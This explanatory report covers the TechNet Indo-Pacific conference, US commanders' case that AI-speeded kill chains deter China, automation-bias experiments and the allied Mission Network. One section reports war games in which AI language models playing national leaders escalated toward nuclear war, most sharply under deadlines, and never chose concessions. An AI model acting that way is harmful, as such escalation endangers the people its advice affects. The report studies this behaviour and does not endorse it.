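# The TechNet Indo-Pacific conference and the use of AI to deter China

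## What is TechNet Indo-Pacific, and who speaks there?

TechNet Indo-Pacific is a defence technology conference held in Honolulu, usually over three days in October or November. Commanders of American forces in the Pacific give speeches about what those forces need, and some 300 exhibitors, nearly all companies, show what they can supply. The subjects are communications, networks, cyber security and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The speakers mostly have China in mind as the rival.

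TechNet Indo-Pacific is organised by AFCEA, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, a non-profit that brings together people from the military, the rest of government and industry. AFCEA International sponsors the conference jointly with its Hawaii chapter, which had more than 700 members according to AFCEA (2019). AFCEA's *TechNet Indo-Pacific 2026* (2026), the home page for the latest edition, gives 2026 as the conference's 41st year, which would put the first in about 1986.

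AFCEA renamed the conference from TechNet Asia-Pacific to TechNet Indo-Pacific in 2019. According to AFCEA's *About TechNet Indo-Pacific*, it did so because many people had come to see the Indian and Pacific oceans as one strategic region, with India as a major player. The US military had renamed its own headquarters in the region in 2018.

### Pacific Command and China

That headquarters is Pacific Command, which directs American forces of every service across the Pacific and much of the Indian Ocean. Its area runs from the waters off the US West Coast to India's western border. The commanders of the Pacific Fleet and of the Army, Air Force and Marine forces in the region work under it and give most of the conference's main speeches. President Harry Truman established the command on 1 January 1947, and U.S. Pacific Command (2026) describes it as the oldest and largest of its kind.

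In May 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis changed Pacific Command's name to Indo-Pacific Command, citing the "increasing connectivity between the Indian and Pacific oceans". The Pentagon restored the old name on 16 June 2026 without changing the command's boundaries. Breaking Defense's *Goodbye INDOPACOM* describes the decision as one of several name changes under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, including those of Army bases. AFCEA kept "Indo-Pacific" in the conference's title but edited the text beneath it, changing the name of the command's network for sharing data with allies from INDOPACOM Mission Network to PACOM Mission Network.

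Speakers explained most plainly why China comes first at the April 2022 conference, seven weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who then led the Pacific Fleet and has led all of Indo-Pacific Command since May 2024, gave the opening speech. AFCEA's *Data Holds the Key to Force Superiority* (2022) reports that he called Russia a serious and present danger and China the "long-range threat to the international order", and said China was working to overturn that order by military and economic means. He discussed China's courtship of small island states as well as combat power. The next day, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner spoke as director of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. AFCEA's *DISA Faces the Indo-Pacific* (2022) reports him saying that whatever was happening in Europe, "China is still a pacing threat". The Pentagon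 uses "pacing threat" to mean the rival against which the military measures its own forces.

Paparo also said that international deterrence would be needed. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, and strategists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial means convincing the adversary that the attack would fail, for instance that an invasion fleet would sink before it landed anyone. Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation or a loss of trade that would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. Both depend on what the adversary's leaders believe, so a weapon can deter them only if they have heard of it, and it might do so even if their beliefs about it are wrong. Commanders therefore have a reason to talk about their capabilities in public and to make them sound good.

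### The editions since 2022

AFCEA held the conference in April and November 2022, and once in each of the following years. The last column of the table shows how many sessions in AFCEA's published programmes mention AI in their titles.

| Date and venue | Theme | Chief speakers | AI in session titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 April 2022, Hilton Hawaiian Village | From Data to Dominance | Adm. Samuel Paparo (Pacific Fleet); Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner (DISA) | 1 |
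| 1–3 November 2022, Hilton Hawaiian Village | From Data to Dominance – Through Partnership | No names in the show guide | 0 |
| 7–9 November 2023, Hilton Hawaiian Village | Accelerate Indo-Pacific Innovation | Adm. John Aquilino (head of the command); Air Vice-Marshal Carl Newman (Pacific Air Forces) | 1 |
| 22–24 October 2024, Hawai'i Convention Center | Free – Open – Secure | Adm. Samuel Paparo (head of the command) | 7 |
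| 28–30 October 2025, Hawai'i Convention Center | Sword & Shield: Ensuring a Secure, Free, and Prosperous Indo-Pacific | Adm. Stephen Koehler (Pacific Fleet); Gen. Ronald Clark (Army Pacific); Lt. Gen. James Glynn (Marine Corps Forces Pacific); Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd (deputy head of the command) | 14 |
| 26–29 October 2026, Hilton Hawaiian Village | Achieving Decision Superiority: Advancing AI, Cyber Resilience and Integrated C5ISRT in the Indo-Pacific | No names on AFCEA's home page | AI in the theme |

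Newman, an Australian officer, was deputy commander of the American air forces in the Pacific when he spoke. Pacific Air Forces (2023) confirms both his speech and that year's theme. AFCEA had listed Paparo as the confirmed closing speaker for the last day of the 2025 conference, but its magazine reported a speech that day by his deputy, Rudd, who presumably stood in for him.

The 2026 pages of AFCEA, the organiser, list the conference for 26–29 October at the Hilton, and they are a better authority than the listings that disagree. Showsbee's *TechNet Indo-Pacific 2026*, an entry in a trade-show directory, gives 3–5 November at the convention center. NITAAC's *TechNet Indo-Pacific*, a notice from a federal contracting office that planned to exhibit, gives the Hilton but a start date of 27 October, which AFCEA had also advertised in 2025.

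AFCEA's wording of the theme varied, but every version begins with decision superiority, the military's term for understanding a situation and acting on it sooner and better than the adversary. The wording in the table adds AI, cyber resilience and "C5ISRT", which covers command and control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. After registration opened, AFCEA's *About TechNet Indo-Pacific* gave a different subtitle, which replaced AI with "Accelerating Super Intelligence Integration" but did not explain what that would involve.

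Paparo had already called decision superiority "the most important capability we are pursuing" in April 2022, and Aquilino made it his first priority in November 2023. AI became prominent in the programme later. AFCEA's *Show Guide* (2022) for the April edition listed one AI session, a panel of senior women in cyber security on the challenges of AI and machine learning. AFCEA's *Show Guide* (2022) for November had titles on cloud software, 5G and zero trust (a security design that checks every user and device, wherever they are on the network), but none that mentioned AI. Although ChatGPT came out four weeks later, the only AI session in AFCEA's *Show Guide* (2023) was a late-afternoon panel for "emerging leaders" on using AI responsibly. One of the magazine's reports in AFCEA's *Technet Indo-Pacific 2023 Coverage* (2023) was headlined "Looking Past the AI Hype".

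The change came in 2024, when AFCEA's *Show Guide* (2024) listed an industry panel on AI "as a Warfighting Advantage", a session by the command's communications staff on bringing AI to units in the field, and a class in coding with Claude, Anthropic's model. AI was still one subject among several. *U.S. Indo-Pacific Commander Speaks at AFCEA's TechNet Indo-Pacific Conference* (Bellino, 2024), written for the command, listed it alongside private 5G networks, cyber operations and the training of signal teams. In 2025 the industry panel on AI moved to the keynote stage, where AFCEA's president, the retired Army general Susan Lawrence, moderated it. Koehler called AI one of his top priorities, according to GovCIO Media's *4 Takeaways from AFCEA TechNet Indo-Pacific 2025* (2025).

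The doubling from seven titles to fourteen overstates the military's share in this. Eight of the fourteen in 2025 were twenty-minute "innovation showcase" talks, with titles that mostly read like product pitches, compared with three of the seven in 2024. Outside the showcases, the number rose from four to six. Some of the increase therefore reflects what exhibitors wanted to sell, and a company can put "AI" in a title whether or not its product has changed much. The 2026 theme is better evidence of the military's interest, since AFCEA says on its home page that it built the programme around the command's emphasis on information and decision superiority.

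### How the event works, and who pays

A day at the conference begins with breakfast and a keynote, followed by one or two more keynotes with panels in between. Two panels recur from year to year. The J2 panel is made up of intelligence officers, and the J6 panel is made up of officers responsible for communications and computers (J2 and J6 are standard labels for branches of a joint military staff).

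Smaller open stages surround the keynote area. The command has its own theatre, where its staff have spoken on cyber operations and the electromagnetic spectrum. DISA has another, and its separate timetable for that stage, *TechNet Indo Pacific October 2024* (2024), includes a session on cloud computing for forces outside the continental United States. A third, the Kūkākūkā Theater, mixes official and commercial speakers. In 2025 the programme also had a drone demonstration, a hacking contest, a robotics show for students and an afternoon when Marine Corps Forces Pacific met small businesses. AFCEA has promised a restricted programme of technical papers for 2026 in addition to the open one.

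The exhibition hall takes up most of the floor. The exhibitor list in the show guide from AFCEA (2025) has 305 entries as of 25 September 2025. Thirteen are government or military bodies, including DISA, the National Security Agency, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Coast Guard. A handful, including AFCEA itself, are charities, colleges or associations. The rest, more than nine in ten, are businesses. They include technology companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Cisco, arms makers such as BAE Systems, L3Harris and the drone company Anduril, and makers of cables, cases and display screens.

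These businesses also pay much of the cost. For 2026, GovEvents' *TechNet Indo-Pacific* lists free registration for serving military, government staff and academics, while industry attendees pay $750 to $995. Companies can also buy "supporting partner" packages, which put their names on parts of the programme. In 2025, IBM sponsored the opening keynote, ManTech and SMX sponsored two keynotes the next day, and SAIC sponsored the closing one. Red Hat sponsored the J6 panel. Companies also sponsored the coffee and tote bags.

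AFCEA (2024) pitched the conference to exhibitors as their "best chance of the year" to show their systems to the region's top decision-makers "and influence their purchasing decisions". It expected more than 4,000 people that year, twice the figure it had given for 2019.

### What a commander's speech is evidence of

Speeches at TechNet are good evidence of what commanders want from industry, because commanders often use them to make requests. AFCEA's *Accelerating Decision Superiority Is Key* (2023) reports that Aquilino closed that year's conference by describing three sets of capabilities "that you need to help deliver to me": ways to make it harder for the adversary to operate, a constant picture of the battlefield precise enough for targeting, and links from that picture to the weapons. In 2025, according to GovCIO Media, Brigadier General Michael Smith, the command's head of communications,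 said his team had found 30 major gaps in its information technology, and he asked for automated tools to hunt for intruders on networks. The armed services and defence agencies buy most of the equipment that regional commanders use, so a public list of needs is one way for a commander to press both them and their suppliers.

The speeches are weaker evidence of how those needs rank against each other, because officers tailor their remarks to an audience of communications specialists, sometimes openly. According to AFCEA's *How the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Views Tech Priorities*, Rudd told the 2025 audience that the contest over networks was the trend "perhaps most germane to this crowd". In 2022, Paparo called the conference's theme the key to decision superiority and AFCEA's field "the pillar", though he might well have chosen a different field if he had been speaking to shipbuilders.

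A speech alone does little to establish whether a system works. Rudd said that AI equipment had produced aiming solutions against ships in two minutes during an exercise, faster than an adversary's comparable system. The published account doesn't give the equipment's accuracy, the test conditions or the adversary system's time, so outsiders can't check the claim. An officer may have good reasons to withhold such details in public. AFCEA warns attendees that adversaries use conferences to collect information, so speakers must assume that some of what they say will reach Beijing.

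Admissions of weakness deserve somewhat more trust, because they don't usually flatter the generals who make them. Skinner conceded in 2022 that the Pentagon's old systems were "being pummeled" by heavy use and that its data centres were in the wrong places for a possible war. He told the companies in the room, "I need to know how to better leverage what you [industry] have sold me." Still, an official asking for new equipment has some interest in describing the old equipment as inadequate.

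Most of these remarks reach the public through the host, AFCEA. Its official media arm, SIGNAL Media, publishes the association's magazine, and SIGNAL's reporters wrote the fullest accounts of the speeches by Paparo, Skinner, Aquilino and Rudd. AFCEA's 2026 rules forbid ordinary attendees to record the proceedings, though accredited journalists may photograph and film. GovCIO, whose media arm covered the 2025 conference, had a booth there, and most of the other accounts come from the military's own press offices. None of this makes the quotations unreliable, and SIGNAL does print cautions. One report in AFCEA's *TechNet Indo-Pacific 2025 Coverage* (2025) predicts that AI will affect every function of war in the command and adds that "it should be applied carefully". But SIGNAL's reports on the four speeches quote no outside experts and don't compare any commander's claims with budget documents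 or test results.

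## How is AI supposed to deter China, and does the argument hold?

American commanders argue that AI will help their forces find and stop an invasion, and that Chinese leaders who know this will be less inclined to attempt one. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California in December 2025, Admiral Paparo said AI tools could give American forces decision superiority and help convince adversaries that they would lose far more than they gained from aggression, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. There is some evidence that AI speeds up military decisions, but much less that Chinese leaders have noticed this or would hold back because of it.

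### Paparo's three trends

At the forum, Paparo described three changes in warfare, according to the transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). Information and cyber operations have become powerful ways to change political outcomes. Cheap drones have made territory harder to seize. Precise strikes that get through an enemy's defences have become cheaper and more useful.

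The point about drones matters most for Taiwan. Planners traditionally assume that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. Paparo said that if both sides had drones, the ratio might be closer to twenty or even a hundred to one, though he gave no source for those figures. He clearly thinks that drones mostly favour the defence, which suits an American strategy of denying China the "first island chain", the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The Washington Times (2025) reversed his meaning by reporting the trend as an increase in the attacker's power.

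Paparo placed these three trends within a "megatrend", which consists of the quality of data, computing power and algorithms, and how well people use them. Both news outlets shortened this to AI. AFCEA reported that his deputy, Lieutenant General Rudd, had told TechNet five weeks earlier, on 30 October, that Paparo's "mega trend" was the competition for networks. The two versions are compatible, since algorithms need data and a force spread across an ocean needs a network to move that data. But Rudd put the network first, saying that none of the rest would work without one.

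### Where AI could save time

The commanders' case for speed rests on the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it. Suppose a Chinese landing ship is crossing the Taiwan Strait. A satellite, aircraft or drone has to detect it, and analysts have to identify it as a warship and not a ferry. Staff then choose a weapon within range and work out where the ship will be when the weapon arrives. A commander decides whether to fire, and the weapon flies to the target. Afterwards someone has to check whether it hit.

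Officers want AI mainly for the steps between detection and the decision to fire. At TechNet in 2025, Colonel Jared Voneida, of the command's communications staff, asked for help with identifying targets and pairing weapons with them, according to AFCEA's *AI Will Affect Every Warfighting Function in Indo-Pacific Command*. He argued that an observer in an infantry battalion can follow the fight in his head, with notes strapped to his knee, but nobody can do that for the whole Pacific. GovCIO Media's *Pacific Commanders* quotes a colleague, Colonel Toby Hlad, as saying that commanders in a Pacific war could not go out and look at the fighting, as commanders could in Iraq and Afghanistan.

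The best public evidence that AI saves time comes from the 2026 war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command heavily used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short period. A war with China would be a harder test, because many targets would be moving ships and China could presumably do far more than Iran to jam the links that guide American weapons to them.

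Rudd's TechNet example of AI computing shots against ships in two minutes came from Valiant Shield, a military exercise in the Pacific. Forces ran an open-source AI model on a commercial rack of computers from Austin, Texas, that was small enough to sit near the fighting. The training took place on a range in the Philippines. Rudd said an adversary's land-based system was slower. Rivals had designed their systems to act faster than Americans could decide, he said, and "the cycle just reversed". He also described plans for a shipboard version and for others in modular data centres in Australia.

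That conclusion goes well beyond the example. Besides the accuracy, the test conditions and the rival system's time, AFCEA's account omits when the two minutes began, how many ships the equipment was tracking, whether anyone fired a weapon and who would have approved the shot. Two minutes would be impressive if counted from the first detection of a ship, but much less so if counted from when someone else had found and identified it.

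Suppose the whole chain takes 20 minutes, and computing the shot takes 10 of them. If AI cuts that step to two minutes, the step is five times faster, but the chain still takes 12 minutes. The saving could still be valuable, because a ship travelling at 20 knots covers nearly seven nautical miles in 20 minutes and four in 12. If no sensor keeps watching the ship, the area in which it might be shrinks by almost two-thirds. But even an instantaneous calculation would leave a 10-minute chain, so to go much faster, the military would have to save time on other steps, including the commander's decision.

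### "Speed wins"

The Pentagon has since based its AI strategy on speed. The strategy is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the department tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to do what people intend. The department also orders officials to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

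Two of the strategy's seven lead projects relate directly to the commanders' argument. Agent Network is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project Grant is to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", though the memorandum doesn't explain how. The wording suggests that the Pentagon wants to act, watch how an adversary responds and adjust, which would at least address whether deterrence is working.

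U.S. Indo-Pacific Command took up the same premise at its AI summit on 23–24 February 2026. The command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026) describes military and technology leaders discussing how to use AI in warfare, build infrastructure that could survive attack and get good data. According to the summit's executive brief, victory will go to the side that can "develop, deploy, and adapt algorithms fastest". The command was itself fairly new to using AI. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes preparations in June 2025 for its first use of online AI tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

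The strategy and the summit mostly covered how quickly the military adopts new software, while Rudd was talking about how quickly it can aim a weapon. Faster adoption doesn't necessarily lead to faster strikes, since a force could install a new model every month and still take an hour to approve a shot.

### Would Beijing know, and would it care?

Paparo's own description of deterrence is a good test of his argument. In a speech in Honolulu in May 2025, he described deterrence as a combination of capability, will and the adversary's knowledge of both, according to a summary by DVIDS (2025), the military's media service.

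Faster targeting adds to capability if enough weapons are in range to strike the extra targets. Paparo seems well aware of this. At the Reagan forum, he said he was satisfied with the command's progress on AI tools but dissatisfied with the balance of forces. He said he was confident of winning a war with the forces he had, but worried about the toll.

The effect on will is less direct, because a president would decide whether to fight. Paparo's remarks suggest one way AI might help. He mentioned people who say the United States wouldn't send certain forces into the battle area for fear of losing them, and said he wanted AI to blind the enemy's sensors and fend off its missiles. If Chinese leaders expected lower American losses, they might find an American promise to fight more believable. AI could also weaken American will. Rudd warned at TechNet that social media and AI can now change public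 opinion faster than forces can move, and that what people see online might affect whether troops move at all.

Knowledge is the hardest part of the test to pass. China can count ships by satellite, but it can't judge an algorithm that way. The United States also has reasons to hide how good its algorithms are, because an adversary who learned how a system recognises ships could learn to fool it. This secrecy might help in a war, but it does nothing for deterrence. The AI strategy has a classified annex, and Paparo said at the Reagan forum that the command was exercising with its new autonomous systems in "secure spaces" and not in the western Pacific.

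The military's answer is to show results while hiding methods. U.S. Pacific Command's *AFCEA Event Highlights Mission-Ready AI and PMTEC's Role in Pacific Warfighting Readiness* (2026) quotes Andre Stridiron, the command's training and experimentation programme manager, saying that exercises now run the entire kill chain from senior headquarters down to the units that fight. The release calls this a powerful deterrent because it shows that American forces can defeat threats "in real time under any conditions". This answer is partly convincing, since Chinese intelligence presumably watches the exercises. But the release's claim is weak evidence, because the command would want Beijing to believe it whether or not it was true. The strikes on Iran probably demonstrated American capabilities more convincingly.

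Automation might also make a threat more credible by partly removing humans from the decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may have this effect on nuclear threats. Paparo has ruled that approach out for attacks, saying in May 2025 that "We never lose human agency over offensive power".

### Less time to decide

Critics worry that faster kill chains could make a crisis more dangerous. Rudd told TechNet that AI tools now cut the time from sensor to weapon below the adversary's "own doctrinal threshold", apparently meaning the pace that its doctrine assumes. If Chinese commanders believed that, they might hold back, as Rudd hopes, but they might also shoot first or leave more decisions to machines. American officers would have less time to discover that a contact on a screen was a civilian ship.

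Much of the recent experimental evidence comes from war games played by AI models. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

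GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The model's median peak was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with deadlines. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with deadlines. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne also found that conflict sped up when both sides had high credibility, which contradicts the expectation that credible threats calm a crisis.

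These results are not a forecast for the Taiwan Strait. Claude's median peak stayed around 850 with or without a deadline, so the dramatic change came largely from one model. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, a rule that simulated accidents had moved its choice up the scale. A deadline for winning is also different from a faster kill chain. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that researchers don't yet know what causes the escalation.

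War games set near Taiwan have had mixed results. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), players advised an American president after a carrier group met a large number of Chinese militia boats. According to Payne, the models behaved much more aggressively than human experts and responded strongly to how the scenario was framed. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human security council with an AI one in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The AI council produced long lists covering nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation and humanitarian aid, while the human council concentrated on a few large decisions. An AI adviser that does this might slow a commander down.

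Commanders answer worries about escalation by promising that people will control attacks. Paparo would rely more on machines the more defensive an operation is, which makes sense for shooting down missiles, but defensive decisions can also be disastrous. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner its crew had mistaken for an attacker. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

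### Do officers trust the machine too much?

The Vincennes crew trusted their equipment too little, but most critics of military AI worry that people will trust it too much. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that people can stop questioning a system's output because it seems objective, so that a human approves each strike without really judging it. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, and two recent experiments with military participants found less of it than critics expected.

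For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if many civilians might be harmed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that giving participants more detailed information removed the difference, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

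Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

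| Result, AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging over-trust because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. On that measure, cadets followed bad advice about one time in twelve. They rejected good advice far more often, though some may have done so because they were confident in their first answer. These rejections are a problem for the critics and also for the commanders' argument, because a two-minute firing solution saves little time if the officer who receives it doesn't believe it.

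Neither experiment reproduced wartime conditions. The participants weren't tired or under fire, and they hadn't spent months watching a system get things right, which earlier research suggests makes people less vigilant. Both experiments also tested only how people respond to a recommendation. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, points out that AI may also filter which options reach a commander, and an officer could examine one highlighted building carefully without learning what the software had left out.

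Army leaders speaking in Honolulu in May 2026 acknowledged the danger of trusting AI too much. Major General McPhail, who heads the Army's network command, said that soldiers do the critical thinking and "can't be over-reliant" on AI (Lacdan, 2026, *LANPAC 2026*). Neil Thurgood, a retired general, said that AI would assist commanders and not replace them. Lacdan's account for the Army gives only Thurgood's former military post, but Goodrich (2026), in *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, identifies him as a senior vice president of Anduril, which sells AI-enabled weapons.

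The Pentagon's strategy could make this sort of judgement harder. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. That is sensible if someone has done the tests and reported them honestly. The January memorandum tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and calls for new models to be in use within a month of release. Officers may have little time to learn where one model fails before the next arrives.

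### China is automating too

Any speed advantage depends on what China does. Kahn and colleagues note that China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with AI decision aids in its command structure. If both sides shortened their kill chains by the same amount, neither would gain an advantage and both would have less time to think.

American officials generally believe the United States is ahead of China in AI. At the Reagan forum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, credited the leading American AI companies and better chips. But he worried that Beijing can order a national effort from the top and combine its data more easily. Horacio Rozanski, the head of the contractor Booz Allen, thought China's strength lay in getting people to use AI, and noted that developers had built more new models on Alibaba's Qwen than on any other model. The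 Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) also treats the spread of AI through an organisation as the deciding factor in the American strategy. Rudd's example suggests that a lead could be hard to keep, since a rival can also buy commercial computers and download an open-source model, though the data from exercises would be harder to copy.

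Officials mostly answer that Chinese progress is a reason to go faster. Paparo told the forum that the United States shouldn't handicap itself with limits on AI while its adversaries "have no guardrails", though he wanted people to remain accountable for its use. He added that moving fast meant being ready for something bad to happen and taking responsibility for it. Chinese progress is a serious reason to keep up in case of war, but it is a weaker argument about deterrence, because Beijing has no new reason to hold back if the race leaves the two sides level.

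China could also attack the network that makes American forces fast. Rudd told TechNet that Chinese forces had been developing "informatized warfare", meaning war organised around information and networks, for decades. He said their doctrine emphasises "systems confrontation", which means defeating an enemy by breaking the connections between its sensors, commanders and weapons, without destroying every ship and aircraft. He cited no sign that American AI had made Chinese planners more cautious. If his summary of the doctrine is right, a network that American forces depend on for two-minute firing solutions is an obvious first target. That may be why he told the companies at TechNet that the command's most important need was a network that could survive an attack.

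## Can the United States and its Pacific allies share data on one network?

American commanders expect to fight any war with China alongside allies, so the network Rudd asked for would have to carry data between countries as well as between American units. Some of this sharing is now possible in exercises. In spring 2026, officers from eight nations could open the same live map during war games in the Philippines. But the command had planned to connect 23 nations by the end of 2025, and it didn't claim to have done so in its account of those war games.

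### A network for every partner

The Pacific has no equivalent of NATO, whose members have common standards for linking their networks. The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, among others, and US Indo-Pacific Command built its networks in much the same way. It often made a new one for each country that joined its exercises and ended up with about 20, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM is replacing a pile of partner-nation networks with just one*.

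Brigadier General Mark Miles, who ran the command's communications until 2024, described what happened if Australia joined an exercise with Japan at the last minute. The Americans had one network for sharing with Japan and another for sharing with Australia, and data couldn't pass directly between them. If an Australian aircraft spots a hostile ship and reports it on the Australian network, someone has to copy the report onto a thumb drive or CD and carry it to a machine on the Japanese network, or sit in front of two screens and relay it. That could easily use up the few minutes AI might save in aiming a weapon. With 20 networks, there are 190 possible pairs to bridge.

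The Americans' own systems are fragmented too. In June 2026 Lieutenant Colonel David Courter of DISA complained of 11 separate secret networks on the island of Oahu, where the command has its headquarters, and five versions of an older coalition system. DefenseScoop's *DISA testing Mission Partner Environment capabilities in Indo-Pacific* (2026) quotes him as saying the agency has to simplify these systems to defend them.

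### How the Mission Network works

The command wants to replace this collection with one system, the Mission Network. It offers phone and video calls, chat, email, file sharing and a "common operational picture", a live map of friendly and enemy forces.

Older networks mainly restrict who can enter. Anyone cleared to enter can see much of what is inside, so the simplest way to keep a document from one ally is to put that ally on a different network. The Mission Network combines zero trust with labels on each piece of data. The Pentagon's inspector general calls this approach "data-centric" security in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025).

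Suppose an American analyst adds a ship to the map and labels it releasable only to Japan and Australia. When a Japanese officer opens the map, the network checks who she is and which device she is using. It then compares her nationality and clearance with the label and shows her the ship. A Philippine officer who opens the same map passes the same identity checks but doesn't see the ship. Because the network checks every request, an intruder with one stolen password should reach much less data than on an older network.

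At TechNet in October 2024, Admiral Paparo said the network would keep allies "operating off the same picture at all times". But Abe Webb, who worked on the 2026 exercise in the Philippines, praised the ability to tailor the map to each nation's security requirements, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Balikatan 2026 Debuts Groundbreaking Common Operating Picture* (2026). The labels therefore let allies share a map but not necessarily everything on it, and an officer may not know what is missing.

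The software runs partly in the cloud and partly on local servers because, Miles said, the command is limited in what it can put in the cloud. His team packaged it in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so engineers can move more of it to the cloud later. Using both also suits countries with different technical abilities and security rules. Local servers would presumably help if an attack cut the undersea cables.

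The Mission Network mostly serves headquarters. The Army's I Corps has been building a version for units in the field and wants to connect the two. The corps's chief information officer, Colonel Rett Burroughs, talked about putting the equipment in vehicles and "on the backs of soldiers that walk".

AI tools for a coalition depend on all this. If a Japanese radar finds the ship, an American aiming tool like the one at Valiant Shield can't use the radar's data until it arrives in a form the tool can read. A model that draws on several countries' data could also reveal one ally's secrets when answering another, unless the system around it applies the labels to answers as well as to documents.

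Contractors have begun to sell systems that combine these functions. *GDIT puts Vion mission partner environment technology through its paces* (Harper, 2026) describes a kit that the contractor GDIT took to Olympus Fires, an American exercise in the Pacific in autumn 2026. Jason Myers, a GDIT vice president, said the kit checked users' identities against tags on the data and used AI to translate military jargon and acronyms, which can't be translated word for word. Myers was describing his own company's product, and he said GDIT wasn't yet fully on contract with the Pentagon for it.

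### The 2024 plan and the record since

When Paparo spoke at TechNet in 2024, the network had made a quick start. The command first used a basic version that February in Keen Edge, an exercise with Japan that included Australian forces for the first time. Officials then approved it for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The command used it again at Valiant Shield in June and added South Korea over the summer. This was progress, because as late as May, *How to build an effective information network in the Indo-Pacific* (Lehn, 2024) had described the Five Eyes as the only arrangement in which allies shared information as a group.

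Paparo promised "full operational capability" in summer 2025, during that year's Pacific Sentry. The Pentagon uses the phrase to mean that every unit due to receive a system has it and can use it. The command also aimed to connect 23 nations with the main applications by the end of 2025.

The evidence from that summer suggests that the network was unfinished, though it doesn't prove that the network missed its milestone at Pacific Sentry. In July, DoD OIG described the command as "developing" it and found that the Pentagon still shared classified information with allies through multiple bilateral networks. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that in the same month the Pentagon's cyber defence command ran a proof of concept at the command's headquarters that showed the commander a common map. Defense One's *DOD’s IT agency zooms in on secret cloud for strategic partners* (2025) reports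 that in August John Hale, DISA's head of product development, admitted that the Pentagon had "kind of missed the ball" on classified cloud services for coalitions.

The best evidence of progress is Balikatan, an annual exercise in the Philippines. The 2026 exercise ran from 20 April to 8 May with more than 17,000 personnel. Paparo called it the "first operational employment of the network together as the primary command-and-control network", according to Naval News' *New INDOPACOM Mission Network links allies during Balikatan*. He said sensors on the island of Palawan fed a combined command system during a live-fire drill against a simulated landing. Commander James Maligaya of the Philippine Navy said that in a real operation officers "can't just swivel and shift" between screens, and called the network "a good way to start".

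It isn't clear how many countries are now on the network. The command says that eight nations could open the map but names only seven as participants, and Naval News lists six that the network linked. The total is probably higher than eight, since South Korea joined in 2024 and isn't among the named participants, but it could still be well short of 23.

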